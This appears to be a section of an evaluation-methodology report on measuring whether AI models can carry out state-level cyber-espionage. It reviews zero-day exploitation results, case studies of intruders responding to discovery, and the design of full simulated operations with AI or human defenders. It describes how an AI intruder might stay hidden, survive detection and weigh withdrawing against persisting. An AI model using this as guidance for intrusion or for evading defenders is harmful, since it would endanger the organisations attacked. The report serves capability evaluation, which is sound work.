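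In the operating-system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. OpenAI's statement of 1 September says the model combined several flaws to do this. The system card, published two days later, says Astra found several flaws but used only one. If the system card's more detailed account is right, the test shows that Astra can find and exploit a new flaw in a hardened system, but not that it can chain several together. This kind of attack also requires an intruder to already be able to run programs on the machine, so it wouldn't get them into a network by itself.

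OpenAI gives no success rate for either target. One success on each is enough to show that the model can do it, but not how often it succeeds.

GPT-6 Astra should be rated "shown" on the custom tools line of the profile because the browser was a difficult target, no person did the hard part, and experts checked the result, although they were OpenAI's own. Kimi K3 should be rated "partly shown" because it could trigger known flaws but could not turn them into complete attacks, though the test may have let it stop too early. OpenAI's Critical rating requires zero-day exploits in "many" hardened systems, and the company's published expert tests describe two.

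### Irregular's tests on real systems

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark of real phones, databases, networks and online services with their normal defences. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't tell the model where to look. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Some challenges can be solved with a known flaw, so Astra didn't necessarily find 86 zero-days.

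| Difficulty predicted by Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on all three lower levels, so the labels are evidently a poor guide to what a model will find difficult. The score of zero on the seven Elite challenges is also not conclusive, because a model with a one-in-three chance on each would still fail them all about 6% of the time.

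The new flaws Astra found varied widely in seriousness. One let an attacker with network access run commands on servers that use a popular open-source database, including its latest version. Another let a phone app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. A third gave control of a common browser's engine, but the test ran with the browser's sandbox off, so a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox.

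Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while OpenAI reports one against the official release of a hardened browser. Both may be right, because the tests differed. OpenAI's test lasted 41 hours in total and allowed web access, whereas Irregular's tests had no internet access and used other targets. The companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Neither has named the products it tested, so outsiders can't yet tell which explanation matters most.

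### Zero-days as evidence of state backing

OpenAI hasn't published what its browser attack cost. If all 64 helpers had run for the full 41 hours at about $11 an hour each, roughly what GPT-6.2 Astra cost in AISI's December test, the attack would have cost around $29,000. This is a guess based on a different model, and Astra at high effort may well cost more. Still, $29,000 is far below the $500,000 estimate that RAND cites for a Chrome attack.

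One reaction is that zero-days have lost their value as a marker of state backing. A marker's value depends on how much more common it is among states than among everyone else. Suppose that 30% of state intrusions and 1% of criminal ones involve a zero-day. An investigator who initially puts the chance of state backing at 5% should raise it to about 61% after finding a zero-day. If AI increases the criminal rate to 10%, the same discovery should raise it to only about 14%.

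There is no good evidence yet that the criminal rate has risen that far. The public version of Astra at launch refused to write attacks, and Forlini reports that only a small group of testers, including the US government, had access to its full cyber abilities. Criminals can run open models without permission, but Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that one such model, Kimi K3, had no verified successes on FrontierCyber.

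These barriers may not last long. The Decoder reports that AISI estimated the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months. Progress can also be abrupt. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes difficult challenges, some of which required chaining several flaws. Models scored close to zero on them until the middle of 2025 and about 60% by late autumn.

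The other reaction is that states stand out for using flaws reliably inside an operation, and that finding them was never the scarce skill. Lee and Brumley deliberately leave reliable use out of their benchmark. They don't grade whether an attack would still work if the target's software version were uncertain, or whether it could get past security products and leave the attacker with lasting access. A zero-day alone would not have given Stuxnet's developers the understanding they needed of a particular uranium plant, or kept the people behind Triangulation from public exposure for about four years.

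Small differences in reliability matter to a spy. Suppose an attack works 90% of the time and crashes the victim's browser when it fails. A spy who uses it on 20 employees has only a 12% chance of causing no crashes, and any crash might make an employee suspicious. At 99% reliability, the chance of causing no crashes is 82%.

The argument about reliability better explains what makes state operations difficult, but it doesn't make a zero-day a good marker of state-level ability. If reliable use is scarce, investigators should look for signs of reliability instead, such as how often the attack failed, how many versions of the software it worked on and how long it went unnoticed. Reliability may not stay scarce either. Much of it comes from patient testing on many versions of a product, and Astra needed only 12 hours to adapt its browser attack to the official release. Knowledge of an unusual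 target like Natanz will probably stay scarce for longer, since little of it is public.

### Choosing the test conditions

Attacks on software flaws are only one kind of custom tool, so evaluators should also include a target where public tools don't work, such as a network built around an unusual industrial product. They could run the model once with permission to write its own software and once with only public tools. If it does equally well both times, the test didn't require custom tools.

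Tests should use flaws that became public after the exact model version being tested finished training. If the model can search the web, it may still find an explanation of a flaw, so evaluators also need to block web access or check what the model looked up. Each set of flaws is useful only briefly, and OpenAI's set from June to August 2026 will be of little use for testing a model trained in 2027. Unpublished flaws avoid this problem, but evaluators can't ethically leave them unfixed for long.

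Evaluators should report results with and without source code. V8's code is public, and OpenAI supplied source code in its expert-led tests, but makers of routers and remote-access devices, which espionage groups favor as footholds, often keep theirs secret. A lack of source code may be less of an obstacle than it was. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and Sol 55.9%, although understanding a program is only part of attacking it.

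To measure reliability, evaluators should run the finished attack many times on fresh machines with slightly different versions and settings, and count the failures that a victim would notice. Twenty successes in 20 runs show only, at 95% confidence, that the attack works at least 86% of the time. Showing 99% reliability would take 299 successes without a failure. Once the attack exists, these repetitions take little effort.

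The cost per working result has to include the runs that failed. GPT-5.5's one complete success in Lee and Brumley's tests came in a run that cost $17.80. But that configuration took 123 runs, three on each of 41 flaws, at an average of about $10 each, so that success cost about $1,230 in total. The same calculation for Mythos Preview gives roughly $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working attack on one of these flaws.

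Someone outside the laboratory should reproduce the attack on a clean copy of the product, and the product's maker should confirm that the flaw was new to it. Automatic graders also need checking. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, another test on browser engines, couldn't accurately identify which flaw an attack had used, and had to improve it.

Evaluators who find a zero-day should report it privately to the maker and withhold the details until users have had time to install a fix. OpenAI and Irregular both say they are doing this, which is why neither has named the products. In the meantime, an evaluator can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the report, a short code that reveals nothing about the flaw but would no longer match if anyone altered the report. When the evaluator later releases the report, anyone can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that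 it existed when the fingerprint was published.

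## Testing the response to being discovered

Once defenders find a custom tool, its owner has to decide whether to keep using it and whether the access is still worth the trouble.

A discovered criminal can leave or rush the ransom demand, but an intelligence service that wants the ship-engine designs has nowhere else to get them. It has to weigh the value of its access against the tools it could lose and the chance that investigators will learn which government it works for. It may withdraw for good, wait, come back another way or fight the defenders for control of the network.

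State hackers normally fled when American defenders found them, according to Defense One's *Once Stealthy, Russian Hackers Now Go Toe to Toe with US Defenders* (2017), so leaving is not a sign of an amateur. It was news when some stopped fleeing in 2014. State hackers can also return quickly. In 2015, after the Pentagon blocked an attempt on the Joint Staff's unclassified email network, the hackers came back within a week with a completely different approach, according to the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) in The Hill's *NSA chief*. A good state operator decides whether to leave based on what is at stake.

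### Barracuda's email gateways

Barracuda, an American security company, sells a device that screens an organisation's incoming email. From October 2022, a group that Mandiant calls UNC4841 used a zero-day to break into these devices. *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) concluded with high confidence that the group was spying for China.

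Barracuda discovered the intrusions on 19 May 2023 and released a clean-up script on 21 May. The group changed its methods the same day, according to TechTarget's *Chinese nation state actor behind Barracuda ESG attacks*. Over the next three days it was active against victims in at least 16 countries and altered seven components of its main backdoor.

The group then became more selective. It brought in new backdoors, including Depthcharge, which it was using by 30 May, a week after Barracuda's public announcement. Mandiant found Depthcharge on about 2.6% of the compromised devices and another, Skipjack, on 5.8%, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Government agencies and technology companies were prominent among the victims that received the later tools, according to The Record. TechTarget reported that a second surge in early June was the most intense activity Mandiant saw in the campaign, and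 that the researchers believed the group had prepared the new backdoors in case someone exposed it.

This looks like a deliberate response. Investigators could already collect the old tools from the devices, so the group had little reason to keep protecting them. It could still limit how many people saw the new tools, and it used them where access mattered most.

Barracuda told customers to replace compromised devices, and Mandiant advised doing so even if a device had the latest fixes. One of the group's tools could hide running programs from the device's own list, so an owner who saw nothing suspicious couldn't be sure the device was clean. Even replacing the device might not end an intrusion, because the group had sometimes moved from the device into the rest of the network. Larsen and colleagues therefore recommended changing every password and certificate the device had held.

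These reports show that the group responded quickly and selectively, but they don't give the share of priority victims where it kept its access. The group also lost some of its secrecy, because Mandiant published the addresses of its servers and rules for recognising its tools.

### The State Department and the White House

In November 2014, Russian hackers entered the US State Department's unclassified network using several officials' login details. Whenever NSA defenders cut the link between the intruders' malware and the servers that controlled it, the intruders set up another. This went on for about 24 hours, and the defenders eventually won. The department shut down its unclassified email for a weekend and called it maintenance so the intruders wouldn't realise the government was about to expel them, according to the Washington Post report reproduced in the Atlantic Council's *It Took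 ‘Hand to Hand’ Cyber Combat*.

The hackers knew the Americans had found them, but not how much the Americans could see. De Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections* reports that Dutch intelligence had been inside the hackers' own network since that summer and had access to the security camera outside their room. The Dutch told the Americans where the control servers were. The Irish Times' *The spies who beat Russian hackers at their own game* reports that even afterwards, the hackers didn't learn how the Americans had spotted them.

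But before they lost the network, the intruders had used it to email someone at the White House, who then typed a password into a fake page. That got them into the White House's unclassified systems, including servers that held emails to and from President Obama. An evaluator who scored only the State Department network would count the operation as a failure, even though it had gained a better target.

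Much of this account rests on unnamed officials. Richard Ledgett, then the NSA's deputy director, described the 24-hour contest publicly but named neither the country nor the agency, and he gave the wrong year. Nextgov's *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017) reports that the NSA corrected the date and declined to confirm anything else. The motive is also uncertain. Axios' *Russia hacked State Dept in 2014 to test US response* (2017) relays the view that Russia wanted a confrontation to see how far the United States would escalate. If that is right, the intruders stayed partly to provoke a response, so their persistence is weaker evidence of how well they could protect their access.

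### Introducing discovery on purpose

If evaluators wait for defenders to find the intruder, they will see very few discoveries. At a 1% daily risk of discovery, observing 20 would take about 2,000 test-days on average. They can get them much sooner by arranging for the intruder to be discovered.

Because the network is simulated, evaluators can save a copy of it at a chosen moment, together with the AI system's notes and working memory. They can then restart from that copy several times, introducing a different event in each run except one, which has no event. This makes it easier to attribute any difference between the runs to the event. The saved moments should include one before the system has found the engine designs, one after it has set up a second way in, and one late in the operation, when it has little left to collect.

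A disabled account is the most ambiguous event, because the defenders may have found the intruder or the account's owner may have resigned. Evaluators should therefore include some cases in which the owner has resigned, with ordinary signs of a departure such as a farewell email. A system that abandons the operation every time a password stops working could not spy on a target for long.

Isolating a machine (cutting it off from the rest of the network) is a stronger hint of discovery. The system should assume that investigators will examine everything it left there, including any tool or server address it also uses elsewhere.

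A public report on one of the system's tools is different because it changes nothing inside the network. Evaluators can post a mock security bulletin on the simulated internet, which the system will learn of only if it keeps up with such news. State groups seem to react to publicity. Mandia (2017), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told the US Senate that Russia's APT28 kept changing its tools to stay effective as public scrutiny grew. He said it was also using more public code and sometimes replacing its usual tools with software already on the victim's network. For AI, replacing a detected tool may be easier than learning of the report, since Anthropic reported a campaign in which attackers had automated the rebuilding of detected malware.

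It would be better to give the defenders a real lead, such as one machine the intruder has used, and let them work from there. If they disable an account because the evaluators told them to, but have no evidence to follow up, the system will face an unrealistically weak investigation.

### Grading the response

Evaluators should record whether the system still has access a month later, but keeping access can be a matter of luck. An intruder that hasn't noticed it was discovered will carry on, and against weak defenders that may be enough to keep its access. The evaluators should also grade four things separately.

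| Question | Poor response | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system notice? | Keeps trying the disabled account | Considers discovery as an explanation and looks for other signs |
| Does it judge how much the defenders know? | Assumes that they know nothing, or everything | Works out what the lost account or machine could have revealed |
| Does it choose sensibly between stopping and continuing? | Does the same thing whatever the stakes | Weighs the access against the tools and the sponsor's secrecy |
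| Does it protect what remains? | Uses an exposed tool on more machines | Retires whatever the defenders could recognise and keeps the rest separate |

Evaluators can grade the second question without disturbing the real run by pausing a copy of the system and asking it how likely the defenders are to know about each machine. They then compare its answers with the defenders' notes.

A system doesn't need a perfect score to match a state group. The State Department intruders clearly noticed they had been discovered but badly misjudged how much the defenders could see. UNC4841 protected its new tools well, as far as outsiders can tell.

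### When stopping is the right answer

Suppose defenders at the engine company have just noticed an intruder. If the intruder carries on, there is a 60% chance that it keeps its access and a 40% chance that investigators capture its tools. The service uses the same tools at five other companies, each as valuable as this one, and would lose access to all six if investigators captured them. Leaving now gives up the engine company but keeps the other five. Carrying on keeps an average of 3.6 companies (60% of six), so the intruder should leave.

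If the service uses the tools at only one other company, leaving preserves one intrusion, while carrying on preserves an average of 1.2, so the intruder should now stay. Nothing has changed inside the engine company's network, so an evaluator who sees only that network can't tell which choice is right.

If a test rewards only persistence, the intruder that left in the first case would fail despite making the better decision, and a system that never considers leaving would get full marks. Developers who trained or adjusted systems to score well on it would produce reckless ones, which a real intelligence service might not want to use.

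Evaluators can fix this by giving the system the same discovery in two runs, once with instructions that make stopping the better choice and once with instructions that favour continuing. The system passes only if it chooses correctly in both. A system that always continues, or one that always stops, would be right in half the runs but pass none of the pairs. The stakes should differ by more than in the close case above, 1.2 against 1, which would make a poor test because a sensible operator could choose either option.

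The evaluators must tell the system what else the tools protect and how much the sponsor minds exposure, since a human operator would know both. They should also tell it that the defenders' actions are part of the exercise, because a well-behaved model might otherwise take a disabled account as a request to stop. If the system refers the decision to a person, the evaluators can still grade what it noticed and how it assessed the situation, but they can't grade it on the choice, which the person made.

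### Adding recovery to the survival calculation

The survival formula assumes that every discovery ends the operation. If an intruder survives a share r of its discoveries, and the daily chance of discovery is p, the daily chance that the operation ends is p(1 − r). With a 1% daily risk of discovery and 60% of discoveries survived, that chance is 0.4%. The share of operations that last 180 days then rises from about 16% to 0.996¹⁸⁰, or about 49%.

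| Discoveries survived | Daily chance that the operation ends | Still running after 180 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 16% | 3% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 28% | 8% |
| 60% | 0.4% | 49% | 23% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 84% | 69% |

Surviving 60% of discoveries therefore extends an operation as much as cutting the daily risk of discovery from 1% to 0.4%. But the lower risk is better for a spy. If the daily risk stays at 1% and operations survive 60% of discoveries, 49 in 100 last 180 days. Defenders discover 33 of those 49 at least once and never discover the other 16. Those 33 victims know that somebody broke in, and may feed the intruder false documents or work out who sent it.

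The calculation is also optimistic, because defenders who have found an intruder once will look harder for further signs of it. If the daily risk of discovery triples to 3% after the first discovery, and the intruder still survives 60% of discoveries, only about 31% of operations last 180 days.

Estimating r takes a fair number of discoveries. If a system survives 12 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 36% to 81%. With p at 1%, the share lasting 180 days could then be anywhere from 32% to 71%. Evaluators should exclude runs where the system ought to stop, because counting a sensible withdrawal as a failure to survive would make the estimate of r too low.

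### What published tests have scored

No published evaluation appears to score whether an AI system makes good decisions after discovery. Several come close.

In their persistence benchmark, Chen and colleagues revoke the model's login and restart machines only after the model has finished working, so the benchmark measures how well the model prepared for losing access.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, put AI defenders into networks that an AI attacker had already beaten without opposition. On one network with six machines and another with 30, the best defensive arrangement cut the attacker's success from 100% to zero. They measured success by counting the flags or machines the attacker captured, so the results don't separate what it took before discovery from what it kept or regained afterwards.

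One of their experiments shows how much the attacker's survival depends on the defender. On a simulated company network, the small model alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 had, and removed some of its malware. But it didn't change the passwords, and it locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as it had taken with no defender. Given the defender's mistakes, this result isn't good evidence that the attacker recovered skilfully.

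In *ZERO-APT* (2026), an AI attacker, defender and judge take turns until the attacker reaches its goal or they reach a limit of eight to 12 rounds. An attacker that wisely withdrew would presumably just run out of rounds. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) comes closer to testing the choice between stopping and continuing. Honeypots are decoy machines that lure intruders, and the attacker has to decide whether a suspicious machine deserves more effort. However, it risks only a limited budget and has no sponsor or other operations to protect. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) studies how AI attackers recover from errors, but on a network with no active defender, where being detected does not get the attacker blocked.

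On the capability profile, response to discovery should be graded "not tested" for all the AI systems in these studies. The fastest-detected attacker in *Synthetic APTs* went on to take all 12 machines, and a generous grader might call that "partly shown". But continuing after an alert is weak evidence of responding to it, and nobody graded whether the attacker knew the defenders had seen it.

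## Designing a test of a whole operation

The tests described so far each examine one line of the capability profile. A real intruder has to manage all five in the same network, and what it does for one affects the others. A noisy break-in, for example, makes it harder to stay hidden for the next three months. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* likewise criticizes isolated hacking tasks for leaving out the uncertainty of a real campaign and the way its steps depend on one another.

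### Stating the claim

Evaluators should begin by writing the claim as one precise sentence. For the ship-engine company, it might be: "In December 2026, this version of the model, working alone and starting from outside, can steal two successive sets of engine designs from a company with its own security team at least as often as ten experienced professionals given three months." This claim is at OC3 on RAND's scale because it compares the model with ten experienced professionals.

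The claim needs a date because defences change. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that an ability that is advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice later. A model that beats a network with 2024's defences hasn't necessarily matched the state hackers of 2026, because they may find that network easy too.

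How hard the test network must be depends on which attacker the model is being compared with. AISI estimated that people would need about 20 hours to complete its earlier 32-step network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. That is half a working week for one person, so even a perfect score on that network couldn't show that a model can do what ten professionals do in several months.

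### Choosing the network and the goal

The goal should be something a sponsor would want, such as copying the engine designs to a server outside the company. Control of an administrator's account is easier to check, but it is only a step towards that goal. Telling the model to take over as many machines as possible is worse, since it rewards opportunistic behaviour.

To test whether a model can work alone, evaluators should give it the goal and no hints, but hints can help them find out why a model fails. *AgentCyberRange*, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, lets evaluators give a model only the address of an entry point, add a map of the network, or add both the map and details of the weaknesses. GPT-5.5's success rate on the network tasks rose from 31.7% with only the address to 46.3% with the map and the details. It still failed more than half the tasks, so finding the weaknesses was only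 part of its difficulty.

The network should resemble one that a real company might run. Many companies check passwords and store files through cloud services, and AISI acknowledged that networks without them, like the one in its December test, are unusual today. Real cloud services belong to someone else, so evaluators can either build a local imitation or arrange a closed-off copy with the provider. The imitation is safer but may lack the real service's weaknesses and monitoring, while the copy is more faithful but harder to organise. An imitation is probably good enough unless the claim is about cloud attacks.

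Leaving out ordinary users makes a test too hard in some ways and too easy in others. The model has nobody to trick and no everyday activity to hide in, but there is also nobody to report a strange email. Simulated users help, but if they do the same things at the same time each day, an intruder will stand out more than it should.

Most real companies also have a few old machines that staff are afraid to update. These usually help an intruder, but probing them can make them crash and attract attention. Evaluators should base the number and age of these machines on a real company's inventory. If they fill the test network with old machines, a success will support only a claim about weak targets.

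Finally, the test should include false alarms, and the defenders should face a penalty for responding to one. If they can cut off any machine without penalty, their safest tactic is to cut off everything suspicious, which a real company wouldn't tolerate. Evaluators could count the working hours that the simulated staff lose and set a limit.

*Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes a persistent trade-off between rigour and realism in earlier research on AI attackers. A realistic network makes grading harder because its builders can't list every route through it, so they can't give marks for each step along an expected route. They can still check the outcome rigorously by confirming that the designs left the company and reviewing how the model got them.

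### Starting outside or already inside

Only a test that starts outside the network covers the whole claim, but many runs may end before the model gets in. If it gets in on 20% of attempts, only about four of 20 runs will show what it does afterwards. If the model instead starts inside, with an ordinary employee's account, every run can show this. Starting inside also resembles real operations in which a state buys a password or recruits an employee.

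It makes sense to test both breaking in and working from a supplied account, and to report the results separately. Multiplying the two success rates wouldn't give the rate for a whole operation, because an intruder that breaks in by itself may leave traces that one given an account doesn't, which would make defenders more likely to find it later.

Evaluators also need to check that the model starts where they intended. In AISI's December test, a mistake in the router's settings gave the models access to protected internal services from the beginning, although they had no login details. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test starts from outside and inside the network separately in the next version. Before the first run, someone who didn't build the network should try to reach the protected machines from the model's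 starting point.

### Staffing the defence

| Defence | For | Against | Lines of the profile it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cheap and identical in every run | Noise costs the intruder nothing | Custom tools; whether access survives routine changes |
| Automated endpoint protection | Cheap and nearly identical in every run | Nobody investigates its alerts | The same, with tools that must get past security software |
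| Human security team | Directly tests a claim about evading people | Expensive, varies between shifts, expects an attack | All five |
| AI defender | Cheap enough for many runs | May be much better or worse than a human team | All five, but only against that defender |

Endpoint protection, the software on each machine that blocks or reports hostile programs, is a weak substitute for a security team. When antivirus software in *AgentCyberRange* removed a program that an AI agent had planted, the agent could alter the program and quickly regain access. In a well-run company, security staff would also have learned from the removal that somebody was in the network.

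A human team costs much more. Keeping two analysts on duty around the clock for 90 days takes 4,320 hours of work, or about $430,000 at $100 an hour. Twenty such runs, one after another, would cost over $8 million and take about five years. It would be cheaper for one team to watch ten small networks at once, much as commercial monitoring companies watch several clients. Some of the networks should have no intruder, so that the team can't assume that every odd event is an attack. But analysts who catch the model in one network will look for the same behavior in the others, so the runs are no longer independent.

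AI defenders make many runs affordable, but how well they defend is uncertain. In *Synthetic APTs*, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to notice an attacker that took over an entire company network. Evaluators can calibrate an AI defender by having people respond to the same attacks. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) did this on a small scale with five people experienced in reading security logs. Three faced one attack strategy and two faced another, and they could respond only through a simple web form. The study had too few people and gave them too few options to show how well human defenders do, but a larger version would be valuable.

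A good compromise is to use the same network for many runs with an AI defender, a few with a human team and a few with no defender. Keeping the network the same, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did, lets evaluators attribute a change in the attacker's success to the defence. If the model does much worse against people than against the AI defender, the runs with the AI defender can't support a claim that the model can evade a security team.

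### Fixing the tools, budget and safeguards

Next, evaluators should specify the model version, the software around it, how many copies can work together, and what human help it will get. They should let the model's developer adjust this setup on a separate practice network, then freeze the setup. Adjusting it on the test network could give the model hints about how to succeed there.

A fixed budget makes models easy to compare but can hide what they can do. Liu and colleagues allowed 500 actions and two hours for each attempt on a network. One of the weaker models, GLM-5.1, used an average of 111 minutes, so it probably ran out of time quite often. If the claim is that a model matches a human attacker, the model's budget should be related to the attacker's. An OC3 team can spend up to $1 million. A test that stops the model after $500 of computing may show that the model is cheap to use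 or that it got stuck, but probably won't show the limit of what it can do.

Evaluators could instead increase the budget until extra spending no longer improves the results. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, they should report it as a minimum. AISI described its December results as showing minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

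Whether to disable safeguards and how to count refusals both depend on whether the claim is about the model's ability or the released product. Liu and colleagues left 12 attempts out of Claude Opus 4.7's success rate because the model had refused to continue for safety reasons. That is reasonable in a test of ability, but in a test of the product each refusal should count as a failed attack.

### Running human comparison teams

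Without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether a model failed because it was weak or because the network was nearly impossible to compromise. The human teams should have the same goal, starting access and defenders as the model. They should also have enough time to prepare, since people using an unfamiliar toolkit will do badly for reasons that have little to do with skill.

A team of ten should include people with different jobs. SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats* quotes the MITRE researchers who developed the OCCULT testing framework as saying that such operations have often needed multidisciplinary teams and a sponsor with extensive resources. For the engine company, the team might include people who write tools, people who operate quietly inside networks and someone who understands engineering files.

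Cost is the main obstacle. Four OC3 teams spending their full budgets would cost $4 million. If two of them succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the human success rate would run from about 7% to 93%, too wide to be much use as a standard for the model. Evaluators can learn more from a few teams by recording how long each stage takes and where the teams get stuck. At OC4, with 100 people working for a year, a full comparison is unlikely outside a government.

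Expert estimates are a cheaper substitute. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) asked ten attack specialists at Google about 13 historical operations, including Stuxnet and SolarWinds. The specialists estimated how many days each phase would take a Google security expert of median skill without AI, and how much it would cost in equipment and other expenses. This method can cover operations that nobody could restage. But the estimates are informed guesses, and for six of the 13 attacks, only one expert initially estimated the costs.

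Participants' existing skill matters when testing a claim about uplift. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) tested whether Meta's Llama 3 405B could make novice or experienced attackers faster and more skilled. Evaluators should keep those two groups separate, because a model that turns novices into competent criminals may do little for a state team. They should also randomly assign people to work with or without the model, since people who volunteer for the AI group may be better at using AI.

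### Defining success in advance

Before the first run, evaluators should record the number of runs, the rule for success on each line, and the allowed reasons for excluding a run. They could lodge the plan with an outside body or publish its cryptographic fingerprint to guard against later changes. Exclusions need a rule because there will always be some. In AISI's December test, for example, an infrastructure problem cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs. Excluding that run made little difference, but excluding every run that ended awkwardly could turn a mediocre result into a perfect one.

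The plan also has to test both concealment and the response to discovery in the same run, although a system that stays hidden will have no discovery to respond to. The evaluators can solve this by giving the defenders a real lead on a set day if they haven't found the system by then. The evaluators judge concealment up to that day and the response from then on. If the defenders find the system earlier, it fails on concealment but can still pass on its response.

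The score sheet below is for an invented run of 90 days at the engine company, with the lead due on day 61.

| Line | Rule set in advance | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen defended target | The designs reach an outside server by day 30 | They arrived on day 9 | Met |
| Sustained access | The system sends the revised designs added on day 45 and still has access on day 90 | It did both | Met |
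| Concealment | No defender identifies the intruder before day 61, and analysts can't link the run to the system's other runs | An analyst identified it on day 23 | Not met |
| Custom tools | The system writes or adapts a tool for the archive's unusual software | It wrote one on day 6 | Met |
| Response to discovery | It keeps access for 30 days when staying is the better choice, and leaves in a copy of the run where leaving is better | It chose correctly in both, and kept its access in the first | Met |

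This run fails to show that the system matches a state espionage team, even though it met four of the five rules and a press release could report that as 80%. The company has known about the intruder since day 23 and could have put false designs in the archive before day 45. The same result would probably satisfy a criminal who only wanted to sell the first set of designs.

Averages across runs can be even more misleading. Suppose the system achieves each of the five features in 80% of runs. If the features are independent, it achieves all five together in only 33% of runs (0.8⁵). To achieve all five together in 80% of runs, it would need to achieve each one in about 96%.

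The features are unlikely to be independent, and evaluators can't tell from the averages how they are related. If the system meets each of the five rules in 16 of 20 runs, it fails each rule four times. Those failures might all fall in the same four runs, so that it meets every rule in the other 16, or they might be spread one to a run, so that it never completes the operation. The second pattern is quite plausible for a system that makes enough noise to be detected when it gets the designs, and stays hidden when it does very little. Evaluators therefore have to count the runs in which the system met all five rules.

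Average progress through an attack has the same problem. In AISI's earlier test, Claude Mythos Preview got through an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but it completed the whole attack in only three of its ten attempts.

The best result from several attempts measures something different from the average result. GPT-5.5 completed an average of 31.7% of the network tasks in *AgentCyberRange*, but it completed 43.9% at least once in three attempts. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry unnoticed, and the lower one to a spy whose failed attempt alerts the target. If every task had the same 31.7% chance of success on each attempt, three independent attempts would complete about 68% of them at least once. The actual figure was much lower, so GPT-5.5 evidently completed some tasks fairly reliably and almost always failed others.

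The number of runs should depend on the claim being tested. For example, 15 complete successes in 20 runs would support, at 95% confidence, the claim that the system succeeds more often than not, but 14 would fall just short.

### Reporting the result

The report should first give the share of runs in which the system met every rule, then the results for each line. Five "shown" grades in a capability profile could come from five separate tests, so the profile should appear with that share before anyone calls the system "nation-state-level".

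The evaluators should publish the claim as they first wrote it, the starting position, who defended the network, the budget, all human help, and the results of the human teams. They should also list every excluded run and every departure from the plan. Readers don't need working attack methods to judge the result, so the evaluators should withhold them but let an independent evaluator inspect the full records.

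### Three published frameworks

The framework by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind follows an attack from early research on the target to the final theft or damage, to find where AI could reduce the resources needed. The researchers first drew up seven common patterns of attack, using more than 12,000 records of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks. They then looked for bottlenecks, meaning phases that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources. The remaining stages are to test a model on those bottlenecks and to combine the results into an estimate of how much it reduces the resources an attack needs. Evaluators look at how long the model takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs and whether it can repeat the work against many targets.

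In the survey of Google's specialists, preparing the attack's tools was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 operations and accounted for about 36% of the estimated cost on average. A model that cut the cost of this phase by 90% would make a typical operation about a third cheaper. That would help an attacker, but it wouldn't mean that the model could run the operation. The averages can also depend heavily on one operation. The final phase cost $525,000 on average with SolarWinds included and $16,500 without it.

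Installing lasting access was a bottleneck in only two operations, but staying in a network may still be hard. The experts estimated effort phase by phase, whereas an intruder has to stay concealed through all the phases, and the framework has no phase for responding to discovery.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested their approach by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now long out of date, 50 unpublished hacking challenges. It solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on operational security, 30% on writing malicious software, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. The researchers are right that most tests neglect evasion and persistence, and they gave both unusual attention. But their challenges mostly tested the four skills separately. If an operation required one success in each, and those successes were independent, the model would complete it less than 0.1% of the time.

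*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework that security experts can use to build their own tests of how AI could help in attacks, and tries it with three benchmarks. On a multiple-choice test about attackers' methods, DeepSeek-R1 answered over 90% of the questions correctly. This is weak evidence for any line of the profile, because knowing about hacking is different from being able to do it, as *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) found when it compared models' knowledge with their performance.

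OCCULT's simulated network, CyberLayer, is more relevant. Models act as attackers in it, and researchers record the models' actions and reasoning. They aim to measure how well a model does a task, how it adapts over time and how visible it is to defenders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*. Few other tests include visibility, which bears directly on concealment.

Kouremetis and colleagues object to all-or-nothing tests, and their objection applies to the joint scoring recommended here. If a model fails every complete run, a joint score of zero doesn't show how close it came to succeeding, and a later version might jump to a high score without warning. This is a good reason to publish the results for each line as well, but not to replace the joint score with an average, because an espionage service can't use an operation that the victim notices, even if every other part works.

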